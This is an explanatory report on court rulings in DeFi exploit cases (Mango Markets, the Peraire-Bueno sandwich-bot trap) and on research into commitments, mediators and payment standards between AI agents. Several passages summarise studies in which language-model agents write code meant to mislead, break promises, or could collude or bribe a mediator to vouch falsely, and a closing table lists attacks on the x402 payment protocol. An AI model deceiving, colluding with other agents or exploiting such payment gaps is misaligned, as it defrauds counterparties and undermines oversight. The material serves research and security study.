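The first was venue, which has nothing to do with whether the trades were lawful. Under the US Constitution, prosecutors must generally bring a case where the crime took place, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors offered two links to the Southern District of New York. Manhattan staff at a firm working for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg bought MNGO, had helped detect his trades, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO because of the false price. Subramanian held that neither event was an essential part of Eisenberg's own conduct.

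The second ground applied only to wire fraud, which requires a false statement or misleading conduct that matters to the victim's decision. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg, by using the "borrow" function, had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian found no evidence that Mango Markets required borrowers to promise repayment. The platform had no terms of service, and the judge wrote that the button could just as well have read "access collateral". Eisenberg had also made no false claim about his collateral, because the platform itself measured the collateral's value.

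This reasoning is close to the careful version of "code is law", since the judge looked for the parties' agreement in what the software did. It is less convincing about the collateral. The platform measured the price correctly, but Eisenberg had created that price so that the platform would measure it. Lying to a human lender about the price would have been fraud, and he got the same result by temporarily making the false price real.

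Subramanian did not extend this reasoning to Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges, which he assessed by their effect on the broader market. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can define what its own users expect of each other, but that the judge did not consider them relevant to conduct elsewhere. AscendEX customers had never accepted Mango's rules, so Mango's code could not excuse Eisenberg's effect on prices there. Most oracle attacks involve trades in another market, so this part of the ruling could apply well beyond Mango.

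### The government's appeal

The two grounds have different consequences. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that a conviction in the wrong court does not prevent a new trial in the right one. The Justice Department therefore had to decide whether to pursue the two commodities charges again, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes. An acquittal for lack of evidence normally ends a case, but the government may appeal if winning would restore a jury's guilty verdict without a second trial, as Sidley's *Back Before the Fifth Circuit* explains in discussing another prosecution.

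Prosecutors used this exception and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cite instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they repaid. They say that Subramanian ignored this evidence and that fraud does not require a written contract.

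The DAO's terms had tried to settle whether a protocol's documentation can create duties that its code does not enforce, and the user guide raises that question again. If it can, users who read the guide but not the code would gain protection, developers would have to be more careful about what they write, and traders could no longer learn all the rules from the code alone.

The federal appeals court for New York does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if it rejects Subramanian's view of borrowing, prosecutors would still have to overcome the venue problem, which he also found with the wire fraud charge. Eisenberg is serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him.

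### A trap for sandwich bots

The second prosecution was against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023, they took about $25 million from sandwich attackers' bots on Ethereum in roughly 12 seconds.

The scheme relied on how MEV-Boost protects the contents of a block. A relay first shows the validator only a header, which is a short summary of the block. The relay releases the transactions inside only after the validator signs the header, which commits the validator to that block. Without this sequence, a validator could read the builder's transactions and rearrange them for its own profit.

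Chowdhary (2026) summarises the court's account in *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter*. The brothers sent eight transactions as bait, and sandwich bots responded by buying the same tokens first. When the brothers' validator received the block's header, it signed a version with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The network could not accept a block with a false header, which gave the brothers time to publish their own version.

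In that version, the bots' purchases still went through, but the brothers sold tokens instead of buying them, as the bait had offered to do. They collected the money the bots had just paid, and the bots were left with tokens they could no longer sell for a comparable price. In one example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million in dollar tokens for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens.

The bots' operators had counted on their transactions executing in a fixed order or not at all. Ethereum's rules do not guarantee this, so the operators were relying on the relay and on the validator's commitment. Ethereum penalises validators that sign conflicting blocks, but the immediate penalty at the time was about one ether, or around $1,800, which was too small to deter a validator when a single block could yield $25 million.

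### What the prosecution and defence argued

Prosecutors described several deceptions. The brothers used as bait a set of apparent purchases that they never intended to complete. Their signature appeared to commit their validator to a block that they planned to replace. Prosecutors also argued that the brothers had presented themselves as honest validators while planning to break the rules such validators follow.

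The defence replied that a pending transaction is not a promise about what comes before or after it. DL News reports an exchange on this point at a later hearing, where the defence also relied on the Eisenberg ruling. In an earlier motion to dismiss, Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the brothers' lawyers emphasised that the alleged victims had programmed their bots to make sandwich trades. Victims' own bad behaviour is not generally a legal excuse for deceiving them, but the bots' record weakens any claim that participants in this market expected fair dealing from each other.

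Coin Center objected most strongly to the "honest validator" theory. Bitcoin's founding paper calls nodes "honest" if they help extend the agreed chain, and Coin Center argued that honest participation in this sense leaves room for aggressive competition. If "honest" also implied a general duty of fairness, validators could commit a crime by breaking an unwritten standard. The objection is fair, but it does not fully answer the narrower complaint about the signature. The false header was a specific act against one safeguard, and a jury could judge it without any general theory of what validators owe each other.

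Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). The jurors had written to her in a note, "Some cried. Many have not slept" (Blockworks, *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*). Prosecutors asked for a retrial (Law360, *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*). The brothers asked Clarke to acquit them, and an industry group, DeFi Education Fund (2025), supported their request.

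### The acquittal of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and both conspiracy charges. She accepted that the header contained false fields, but found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay never checked them, so they could not have affected whether it released the block. She also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, which "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*).

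According to Chowdhary, Clarke accepted that the brothers might have defeated the purpose of MEV-Boost, but she did not consider this fraud. She described the setting as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not used.

Under her reasoning about the false fields, software can rarely be defrauded. A program that checks a field properly rejects a false entry, so nobody loses money, while a false entry in an unchecked field has no effect and is legally immaterial. Fraud remains possible mainly where a program checks a statement but cannot detect that it is false, as when Ostium's contracts accepted invented bitcoin prices with valid signatures. The owner of a program that fails to check statements therefore gets less protection than a person who believes a skilful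 lie.

One could object that the relay did rely on the signature. It released the block because a signature normally binds the validator, and the brothers knew that this one would not bind them in the usual way. The relay's software could not believe that the validator was bound, but the people who wrote it had designed the sequence around that assumption. How far their expectations should count is the same question The DAO's investors faced ten years earlier.

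### What the two rulings leave open

| | Eisenberg | Peraire-Bueno |
|---|---|---|
| Main alleged deception | An implied promise to repay and a claim that the collateral was valuable | Bait orders and a false block header |
| Why the judge rejected it | Nobody required the promise, and the platform valued the collateral itself | The orders promised nothing, and the relay ignored the false fields |
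| Jury's decision | Guilty on all charges | No verdict |
| Status in early December 2026 | Appeal apparently pending | Closed |
| Left undecided | Whether the trades were criminal manipulation in a court with proper venue | Whether the conduct broke other laws |

Both judges asked what the software had required and whether a false statement had affected its response, and both gave weight to the lack of written terms. Neither held that everything the code permits is lawful. Because they are trial judges, their rulings do not bind other courts.

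The Peraire-Bueno acquittal is probably final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked, because there is no guilty verdict to restore. The brothers' acquittal should therefore stand even if the appeals court changes the reasoning that Clarke's and Subramanian's rulings share.

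A civil plaintiff needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some civil claims also do not require deception. For example, a court may order someone to return an unjust gain, though a judge who treats the code as the agreement might not consider the gain unjust. US market regulators brought civil cases against Eisenberg in January 2023, so the criminal rulings do not necessarily settle whether he is liable for the Mango trades.

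The rulings offer little to ordinary victims of sandwich attacks. If a market without terms of use creates no duty of fairness towards a bot, it may not create one towards the trader whose order the bot exploits. Protocols could publish terms that forbid manipulation. But people can use a smart contract directly without visiting the website where the terms appear, and somebody would still have to identify the offender and sue.

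### The settlement vote at Mango

Most victims never reach a trial, and many negotiate. Within days of the Mango exploit, Eisenberg, then still anonymous, asked MNGO holders to approve a settlement and voted for it with tokens from the exploit, but the proposal failed. On 15 October 2022, more than 95 percent of the votes cast supported a second proposal, under which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million. (These amounts add up to more than the prosecutors' total of $110 million because they are based on a slightly higher valuation of the assets.) Mango's treasury would help repay depositors, and the voters agreed to drop their claims against him and not to pursue a criminal investigation.

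Eisenberg presented this as a fair resolution. Cointelegraph's *US prosecutors oppose Mango Market exploiter's motion for acquittal* reports his claim that he negotiated with Mango's insurance fund so that users would keep their money. Depositors did recover funds far faster than they could have through a court.

The agreement was voluntary only in a limited sense. Eisenberg already had the money, so voters were choosing between getting part of it back and possibly getting nothing. Only MNGO holders could vote, and they were not necessarily the people whose deposits he had taken. In January 2023, Mango Labs, a company behind the exchange, sued him for the remaining $47 million and argued that he had obtained the settlement through duress.

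The promise about criminal investigations had even less force, because a vote of token holders cannot bind a prosecutor. The FBI arrested Eisenberg in December 2022, about ten weeks after the vote.

### Pauses and later reversals

A pause stops a contract from accepting some or all transactions. It can save the remaining money, and it gives developers time to find the cause of a loss. But it comes too late if an attacker has emptied the protocol in a single transaction, and it locks out honest users along with the attacker. The people who can pause a contract also become targets, as Drift's council did.

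The power to pause also affects the legal argument. Mango's operators paused the exchange after the exploit, and prosecutors cite this in their appeal as evidence that humans controlled the algorithm. If people can stop a protocol, it is harder to describe it as a set of rules that runs without human judgement. Depositors may also reasonably expect those people to step in when something goes badly wrong.

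Whole networks still occasionally reverse losses, as Cronos's validators did after the Tectonic theft. According to DL News, Gnosis Chain, a smaller network related to Ethereum, changed its rules to recover $9 million lost in an attack on the exchange Balancer. Ethereum has not repeated what it did for The DAO, although some people called for a reversal after the $1.5 billion Bybit theft. The DAO's ether had sat in known accounts for weeks, so developers could move it without affecting other payments. Bybit's thieves quickly passed the money through other services, and taking it back would have harmed people who had accepted it in good faith.

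### What makes a thief accept a bounty

Some negotiations succeed, as Euler's did in 2023. After losing $197 million because of a missing solvency check, the project offered to let the attacker keep 10 percent. When that failed, it announced a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. The attacker returned almost everything within about three weeks.

A simple calculation shows how much such offers depend on the threat of punishment. Suppose a thief holds an amount H and may keep a fraction b of it by returning the rest. If the thief refuses, hiding the money costs a fraction c of it, and the police catch the thief with probability p. Being caught means losing everything and suffering a punishment equivalent to a further loss of F. The thief does better by accepting if

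b × H > (1 − p)(1 − c) × H − p × F

With H at $100 million, c at 20 percent and F at $200 million, an offer of 10 percent works only if the risk of being caught is above 25 percent. If the risk is only 10 percent, the victims have to offer more than 52 percent. Eisenberg kept about 41 percent, which may reflect how both sides judged their chances.

The calculation assumes that accepting the offer removes the risk of prosecution, which was not true for Eisenberg. His arrest may have made later thieves more afraid of being caught, but also less willing to trust a settlement. The two recent court rulings could have the opposite effect. If prosecutors cannot show that an economic exploit is fraud, p falls, and the next victims will have to let the exploiter keep more of the money.

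Offers of this kind have little effect on state-backed groups. Investigators blame the Drift and KelpDAO thefts on attackers working for North Korea, who have little reason to fear a US court, so the informal system works least well for the largest losses. It also doesn't help someone who loses $150 to a sandwich attack, because nobody will negotiate over that sum.

Bounties for returning stolen money can also encourage theft. Euler's reward for reporting a flaw was at most $1 million, but a bounty of 10 percent of the stolen money would have been almost $20 million. Someone who found the flaw and expected such an offer would have earned far more by exploiting it and then negotiating. US prosecutors allege that Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematician, demanded much more. They charged him in February 2025 with taking almost $49 million from the exchange KyberSwap, then offering to return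 half in exchange for control of the protocol. They call the offer attempted extortion.

Agreeing on terms before an attack avoids part of this problem. In 2024, the Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security researchers, published a standard agreement that protocols can adopt in advance. It lets outsiders take money from a contract that is already under attack, provided that they send it to a designated address within 72 hours, and it fixes their reward. A rescuer then has the protocol's permission, unlike someone who finds a flaw, empties the contract and then negotiates. The agreement does not permit anyone to start an attack. It also cannot protect rescuers from prosecutors, although written permission would make it much harder to show that they intended to steal.

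## Commitments between AI agents when the mediator is strategic

The Security Alliance's agreement fixes a rescuer's terms before an attack, when neither side has power over the other. Research on cooperation between AI agents relies on a similar idea. Each agent acts for a person or company whose goals may conflict with other people's, so its promises are believable only if something prevents it from breaking them or penalizes it for doing so.

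The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A gains 1 by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get −2, though each would get −1 if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't change this, because each player still gains by breaking the promise. Situations like this, where individual incentives lead to a worse result for everyone, are called social dilemmas.

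*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several devices that could help agents make commitments, including reputation, delegation, contracts and special hardware. Agents that can read each other's source code have another way to commit.

### Contracts that pay for good conduct

The payoffs above come from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), which adds a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets −1.5, worse than the −1 from cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases, and both players have a reason to sign.

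Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version for games in which agents can observe everything relevant. If one agent may propose any contract from a wide enough range, and every other agent may veto it, self-interested agents will reach the highest possible total payoff.

They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In one, agents score by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others, but a contract lets them pay each other for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at every group size. In the three most complex games, an improved training method nearly always did at least as well as a single algorithm controlling all the agents for the common good. The exception was a two-agent game where the agents had so much space that they hardly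 got in each other's way.

No agent could break these contracts, because the software changed each agent's reward directly. The researchers wrote the terms by hand for each game, so the agents settled only the size of the payment.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate more of the terms. Two copies of a model each try to reach a goal across a board of coloured squares, and every move uses up a chip of the matching colour. On some boards, neither can reach the goal without the other's chips. Six models played on 80 boards.

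Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's moves. On average, they failed to keep 32 percent of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. When players could agree on a contract enforced by software, their combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

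On boards where the players needed each other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract and in 79 percent with a software contract. When the contract was left in ordinary language and another model judged which moves it covered, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games. Players with ordinary-language contracts tended to turn down further trades that they still needed, often citing the contract.

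### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most −2 in the table above, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for this in 2004.

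This program would defect against a well-meaning opponent whose code differed by a single character. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove, with a proof under a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must first prove what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

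They also modelled agents that have only partial information about each other's programs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible, and it increased cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues warn that agents meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

Language models can predict what a program will do without a formal proof, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time.

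In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to cooperate honestly, some to maximise their own score and some to deceive where useful. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code designed to mislead its reader, though they scored little more than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread, and the outcome depended on the game. Score-maximisers took over in one game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, readable code made cooperation possible, but either honest cooperators or deceivers could become established.

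*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that agents may be unable or unwilling to publish their strategies, which is one reason to use a third party instead of revealing code.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a party or program that receives agents' commitments and carries them out or coordinates them. Suppose two players, A and B, are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but will defect for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing independently, so B has a reason to delegate. The same is true for A if B delegates.

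*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with other mechanisms, using six language models and four social dilemmas. The agents proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which to use. On the scale below, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a longer record that includes partners' earlier partners | 23% |
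| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's own conduct | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The averages for mediators and contracts include results from weaker models that often used these mechanisms poorly. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, payoffs under both mechanisms rose to almost 100 percent.

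These results strongly support binding commitments, but the mediator always followed its published plan and the contracts always paid out. The model that interpreted the contracts in Wyse and colleagues' study also had no stake in the game.

### When the mediator also plays

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, question this assumption in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. They describe MEV as "the externalities caused by mediators of commitment devices playing strategically". A transaction is a trader's commitment, and the block producer is the mediator that carries it out. A block producer that also trades can use what it learns from other traders' commitments against those traders.

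A mediator can learn a great deal about agents by simulating them. When two agents read each other's code, each can protect itself, but a mediator may be able to run an agent's program as often as it likes without revealing its own. Suppose a buyer's agent accepts any price up to $100. A mediator with a copy of that agent can try different prices until it finds the limit, then arrange a sale at $100. The trader in the RATO sandwich revealed a similar limit through the slippage tolerance.

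In some auctions, a mediator can cheat without breaking any visible rule. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. An auctioneer who adds a fake bid of $99 collects $99, and the winner cannot tell that the bid was fake. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (2022) explains that a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, does not have this weakness because the winner knows what the price should be.

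Sun and colleagues expect bribery where agents need assurances about each other. Some learning methods assume that an agent can see its opponents' internal parameters. Companies may want to keep their agents' parameters secret and ask a mediator to vouch for these parameters. An agent could then pay the mediator to vouch for false ones, at little risk if no single participant can prove the deception.

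An honest mediator can also receive false information. If it designs a contract from the agents' reports about what they want and have observed, each user has a reason to distort those reports. The contract may then run as written but still produce an unfair result, much as Mango Markets lent against a price that Eisenberg had created.

Finally, Sun and colleagues warn that one agent may take nearly all the gains from cooperation. This follows from Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract raises each player's payoff from −2 to −1, but the proposer can also charge a signing fee of almost 1, which leaves the other player barely above −2 and brings the proposer close to 0. The total payoff is still as high as possible. Letting several agents make proposals is not a simple solution, because Christoffersen and colleagues found that the total may then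 fall short of the maximum.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that a player with a smart contract can gain the advantage of committing first, so that everyone else has to respond. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for this position, for example by stopping rivals' messages from reaching the mediator.

The experiments with language models partially support this warning. When Wyse and colleagues let players trade points on boards where only one needed help, players on 39 percent of the boards made agreements in which only one received anything from the other. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average, and neither player could promise more than 20. But when contracts covered moves instead of points, the stronger player did not benefit significantly, and the weaker player's average score rose by 68 percent. The models did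 not consistently use their bargaining power, though more capable ones might.

### A bribe at the stop light

Sun and colleagues illustrate bribery with two drivers at a crossing, who can go fast, go cautiously or stop. A mediator picks one of four signals at random and shows it to both. If they obey, their payoffs are:

| Signal | Probability | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes fast, B stops | 1/3 | 7 | 2 |
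| B goes fast, A stops | 1/3 | 2 | 7 |
| A goes cautiously, B stops | 1/6 | 6 | 2 |
| B goes cautiously, A stops | 1/6 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | | 4.33 | 4.33 |

For driver A, the average is (7 + 2) / 3 + (6 + 2) / 6, or about 4.33.

The drivers can sometimes gain by disobeying the signal. When it tells A to go cautiously and B to stop, A would get 7 instead of 6 by going fast. B would also gain 1 by going fast if A stayed cautious, but if both went fast, each would get 0. A driver who would lose a deposit of more than 1 by disobeying no longer has a reason to do so. The deposit does not help if a driver's software misreads "go cautiously" as "go fast", and the owner would profit from such an error.

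A deposit from the drivers doesn't constrain the mediator either. If A bribes the mediator to choose "A goes fast, B stops", A gets 7 for certain, compared with an average of 4.33 with an honest mediator. A would therefore pay a bribe of up to 2.67. Sun and colleagues put the mediator's profit at about 2. B's payoff falls from an average of 4.33 to 2.

B can do little even if it knows that the signal is rigged. Going cautiously is still the best response to a driver who is going fast, since it brings B 1 and going fast brings 0. A single draw cannot prove the rigging, because an honest mediator would choose the same signal a third of the time. Not counting the bribe, the drivers' combined payoff rises from 8.67 to 9, so someone who checked only the total would see no harm.

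B could offer a bribe too. If each driver expects the other to buy the signal unless they outbid them, winning raises a driver's payoff from 2 to 7, so each would bid up to 5. If the bidding reaches 5, the mediator collects that amount and both drivers end up with 2. Both would have preferred the honest signal. Competition among sandwich attackers similarly passed most of their gains to block builders.

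### How far the comparison with blockchains holds

Sun and colleagues offer arguments and examples, not experiments with AI agents. MEV also depends on features of blockchains that other systems may lack.

In decentralized finance, traders reveal their intentions before anyone has to act on them. AI agents could negotiate privately, although a mediator must still see enough to do its job. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose running agents on hardware that isolates a program and proves which code it is running. An auctioneer could then prove that its software keeps no record of losing bids. They acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

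The opposite approach is to publish enough for everyone to check the result. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén et al., 2026) describes auctions whose participants can recompute the outcome from authenticated records, so any cheating by the operator leaves a visible inconsistency. These auctions require a fixed list of participants with registered keys.

Many blockchain users are anonymous, so an attacker can return under a new address. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving agents identifiers and linking them to the people or companies responsible for them. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks impractical because one party can run many agents under different names. That objection is strongest in a market open to everyone, because a company that deals only with known suppliers' agents can exclude all others.

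Lasting identities also help agents detect a cheating mediator over repeated dealings. An honest stop-light mediator would have only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of letting driver A go fast ten times in a row. But a mediator can cheat only rarely, when the stakes are highest. Sun and colleagues point to the April 2023 attack on sandwich bots, in which the Peraire-Bueno brothers could gain far more from one block than they stood to lose in penalties. Tewolde and colleagues' results also suggest caution about reputation, which helped language models much less than repeated play with the same partner.

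Settlement on a blockchain is usually final, whereas a bank can reverse a payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that two users could agree to undo a transaction if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other. But the monitor would be another mediator that someone could bribe, and easy reversals could make users less careful and would weaken the commitment. A somewhat weaker commitment may still be better, because *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents that can bind themselves irrevocably can also make more credible threats or lock in a mistake.

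Cooperation between AI agents can create new value, unlike a sandwich attack, in which the parties compete over a nearly fixed sum. This gives a mediator a reason to keep its clients. But the right to leave guarantees clients only what they could get elsewhere. Without a competing mediator, that may be as little as the second player gets after paying the signing fee.

Legal responsibility may be the largest difference. Judge Subramanian threw out Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction partly because Mango Markets had no terms of service. A company that mediates between identified clients can promise in writing not to trade against them or accept bribes, and the clients can sue if it breaks that promise. Sun and colleagues doubt that regulation is fast enough for automated markets, and they favour commitment devices based on cryptography and blockchains. Those devices can prove that a program ran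 as written, but programs on Ethereum ran as written and block producers still profited from ordering transactions. A cryptographic mediator would therefore also need limits on what it can see and choose.

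## Payment and work contracts between AI agents

AI agents already buy services from each other through mediators, mostly for very small sums. An agent might pay a cent for a weather forecast, or hire another agent to translate a document and have a third decide whether the translation deserves payment. Since 2025, companies and Ethereum developers have published open standards for these transactions. Like most DeFi services, these standards are meant to be voluntary.

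### Four standards

x402 lets software pay for something on the web as part of the request for it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced it in May 2025. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that a foundation for the protocol launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google. The name comes from 402, a long-dormant web status code that means "payment required".

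When an agent requests a paid resource, such as a database query, the server replies with this code, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment, usually in the dollar token USDC, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server typically passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that checks it, submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) describes Google's AP2 as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase.

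ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are draft standards for contracts on Ethereum. ERC-8004 describes public registries in which agents have lasting identities and others can leave signed feedback about them. ERC-8183 describes an escrow for jobs, in which a client deposits the payment, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator chosen by the client approves or rejects it.

### One job from discovery to dispute

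*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Rui Sun, Xihan Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides a job that one agent does for another into six stages: discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. One such job would be translating a manual for a company's agent for $50.

The company's agent searches an ERC-8004 registry and picks a translation agent with good ratings. The two agree on the languages, the required quality, the price and a deadline. The company's agent then locks $50 in an ERC-8183 escrow and names an evaluator. An AP2 credential could show that the company had authorised the spending.

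While working, the translation agent might use x402 to pay a cent for each term it looks up in a technical dictionary. It then submits the translation, and the evaluator compares it with the agreed requirements. If the evaluator approves, the escrow pays the translation agent. If the evaluator rejects the work, or the deadline passes without a verdict, the company's agent gets the $50 back.

The escrow's role ends there, so a translation agent that disagrees with the verdict needs a separate procedure, such as a jury whose members deposit money they can lose. The company's agent can also leave feedback in the registry, which may affect whether others hire the translation agent.

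Even if every program in this job runs as written, the company can pay for a bad translation, or the translation agent can go unpaid for a good one. The registry confirms the translator's identity but not its skill. The escrow doesn't check whether the translation is accurate, only whether the named evaluator approved it.

### How much agents use them

x402 processed more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*. That is an average of about 24 cents. Later totals differ widely, partly because an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer of the same type. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats the number of such transfers as an upper bound.

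*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts only transfers sent by known facilitators. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) covers 21 facilitators and reports a much lower total. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted figure.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | First seven months, major facilitators | over 100 million | $24 million |
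| Ling, Zhou and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | Since launch, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | Base, 21 facilitators | 11.6 million | $639,000 |

These totals include more than trade between independent parties. Because facilitators cover the fees, someone can send money back and forth between their own wallets at almost no cost. Ling, Zhou and colleagues classed 21 percent of the payments on Base as fictitious, meaning that the money stayed in one wallet or in a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent took place within groups of linked wallets, which may belong to one operator or to a company that manages many customers' agents. Trade between independent parties was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure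 counts only money that demonstrably reached a service in a public catalogue.

Grigera Naón reports more encouraging data from the analysis firm Chainalysis. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the wait was 18 minutes. The shorter wait could mean that developers are putting agents to routine use, but an operator moving money between its own wallets would also spend it quickly.

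Similar caution applies to ERC-8004's figures. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a data site, counted 1.68 million registrations by late October 2026, of which 12 percent had a readable description. Ten addresses had written 38 percent of all ratings, and 89 percent of rated agents had only one rater. A buyer who relies on these ratings may be trusting the opinion of a single stranger, or a rating the seller wrote under another name.

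### The gap between service and settlement

In decentralized finance, bots and block producers profit by acting between the time a trader signs a transaction and the time it executes. Most x402 sellers charge a fixed price, so nobody can worsen it by trading first, and the main blockchains that carry these payments have no public mempool. But the seller's server still has to either deliver before the payment is final and risk that the payment fails, or wait and risk that the buyer pays and receives nothing.

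Sun, Xiong and colleagues reproduced both problems on a local blockchain. In both tests where settlement failed, the service following x402's default order of steps did the work without being paid. Upfront payment prevented this, but in both tests where delivery failed, buyers paid without getting the service.

Two security studies examined the gap in more detail. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent over 25,000 requests through local blockchains and a public test network, and audited three software kits and four public test services. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested official software kits, their own shop and a commercial system for selling AI answers. They used their own accounts and spent less than a dollar on the main network where they tested the AI service.

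| Weakness | Test setting | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery before payment is final | Simulated payment reversals | Up to 5.18% of requests served unpaid | Li, Wang and Wang |
| An outsider uses up the buyer's authorisation | Public test network | Buyer paid and got no service | Li, Wang and Wang |
| One payment accepted repeatedly | Public test service | 248 deliveries for one payment | Li, Wang and Wang |
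| A web server stores paid content and gives it to others | Local server without protection | All 1,000 unpaid requests served | Li, Wang and Wang |
| Payment for one item accepted for another | Controlled shop | All 100 attempts succeeded | Ling, Chen and colleagues |
| Several requests served before one payment settles | Own shop, main network | Double delivery in 6% of 50 rounds | Ling, Chen and colleagues |
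| Orders exceed the buyer's spending limit | Commercial AI service | 46 of 50 answers unpaid | Ling, Chen and colleagues |
| Service runs faster than billing | Commercial AI service | 45 of 50 answers unpaid | Ling, Chen and colleagues |

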